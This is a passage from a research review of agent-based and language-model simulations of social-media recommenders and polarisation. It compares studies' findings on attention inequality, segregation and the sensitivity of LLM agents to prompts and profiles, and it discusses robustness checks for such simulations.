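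Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise from posting, reposting and following alone, without recommendation algorithms. However, their basic platform includes a content recommender with fixed-rule feedback. Each agent sees ten posts, five from accounts it follows and five that the platform picks from high-engagement posts by accounts it does not follow. Reposts make an author more visible, which brings followers and then more reposts.

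One of their six interventions removes the ranking by engagement and shows the newest posts from strangers instead:

| | Ranked by engagement | Newest first |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of followers | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Gini coefficient of reposts | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Followers of the most-followed agent | 203 | 56 |
| Average followers per agent | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The recommender therefore causes much of the concentration of attention in this model, but not all of it, since spreading the same follows at random would give a Gini coefficient of only about 0.21. Newest-first ordering did not reduce political segregation, and showing agents more posts from the other side hardly changed it. The most successful intervention promoted posts that scored highly for qualities such as empathy and reasoning, but it moved the E–I index only to −0.74, which still leaves 87% of follows within a group. It also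 made attention slightly more unequal.

A recommender can thus be responsible for one problem on a platform and not for another. Recommenders may still contribute to segregation, even though it appears without engagement ranking. One that selected posts for similarity, for example, might add a lot to what users would do anyway. Larooij and Törnberg also didn't run a version without any posts from strangers, so the model can't show what following and reposting do on their own.

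*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) closes more of the loop. Its 1,000 agents follow and unfollow each other while the platform learns from their behaviour which posts to promote. The platform uses a bandit algorithm, which tries different policies and keeps those that earn the highest reward, for example for conversations between people who disagree. To make the agents more realistic, Huang and colleagues trained them on real users' actions on platforms such as X and Weibo. But those users acted under the platforms' own recommenders, so the agents may have learned the effects of past recommendations as if they were preferences. A policy learned from simulated users may also exploit differences between them and real users.

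Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, controlled more of the model by giving every condition in a run the same starting network and users. They compared two ways of recommending. The first added 200 ties to a network of about 250 before the agents began to talk, which makes it open-loop. The second left ties alone and showed each post to four extra people. Both raised polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions, by 0.05 to 0.12 from a baseline of 0.64. When they stopped each run after the same number of post views, the increase was only 0.04 to 0.08, so some of the effect came from agents seeing more posts, whoever had written them. Ties never responded to opinions in either version, so the experiment compares two kinds of exposure without closing the network loop.

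### How far language models stand in for people

Language models can respond to an insult or a joke, which a formula based on numerical opinions cannot, but they also have their own biases. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tested how a single post changed agents' opinions. On average, agents using one model shifted slightly against the proposition under discussion and agents using another shifted slightly towards it, whatever they had read. After a post from the other side, agents moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. If real people do this less often, the simulated network will polarise too much, whichever recommender is used.

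The wording of a profile can matter even more. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 agents who replied to and reposted each other's posts on a fixed network. They wrote the same profiles as either prose or bullet points and measured stance assortativity, a correlation from −1 to 1 that describes how strongly agents interacted with others of similar views. For comparison, they varied the number of recommended posts in the feed.

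| Model | Change from rewriting profiles | Change from a different feed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.194 | 0.001 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| DeepSeek | 0.023 | 0.008 |

With GPT-5.2, a change of format with no sociological meaning had a far larger effect than a change to the recommender. The format barely affected Claude Haiku 4.5, so a researcher who tested only that model would have missed the problem. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) also treats profile construction as a source of polarisation in simulated platforms.

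Results can differ between studies by the same team. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, which Ye and colleagues published in May 2026, doubling the feed from five to ten posts raised assortativity by 0.030 with GPT-5.2, and how often agents were active made no significant difference. In their October paper, feed size had almost no effect with the same model, while activity had a clear one. The settings may have differed, but a result that changes this easily is a weak basis for advising a platform.

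Ye and colleagues propose that the checks on a simulation should depend on the claim it is used to support. If it is only used to suggest a hypothesis, the result should hold when the prompt, seed or model changes. A claim about why something happens needs tests that vary the agents' memory, the rules of interaction and the network. A claim that a platform should change its recommender needs the most checks. They accept that a simulation that passes all these checks is still weaker evidence than a study of people. Language models are trained on much of the same text, so several may produce the same result because they share a stereotype of how partisans behave.

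Some modellers avoid the problem by keeping their agents simple. Koley and Digrajkar chose explicit rules partly because changing one instruction to a language model can alter its other behaviour. Morini and colleagues used a simulator that supports language-model agents but switched them off to isolate the effect of the recommender. Simple rules also make it easier to match random draws between runs, whereas a researcher usually can't control every draw inside a model that runs on a company's servers. But somebody has to choose the rules, and they can choose badly, as when the rules give an agent a 27% chance of following a stranger with no shared interests.

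Realistic-looking output does not settle which kind of agent is better. *Large Language Model Driven Agents for Simulating Echo Chamber Formation* (Gu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents that change both opinions and ties come closer to real echo chambers than earlier models do, but several mechanisms could produce the same echo chambers. A more informative test would be to simulate the X experiment. Researchers could give agents the participants' follow lists, switch their feeds, and see whether they start following conservative activists when the algorithm is turned on and keep following them when it is turned off. The experiment may be in a language model's training data, so a convincing test would need a feed change that happened after that data ends.
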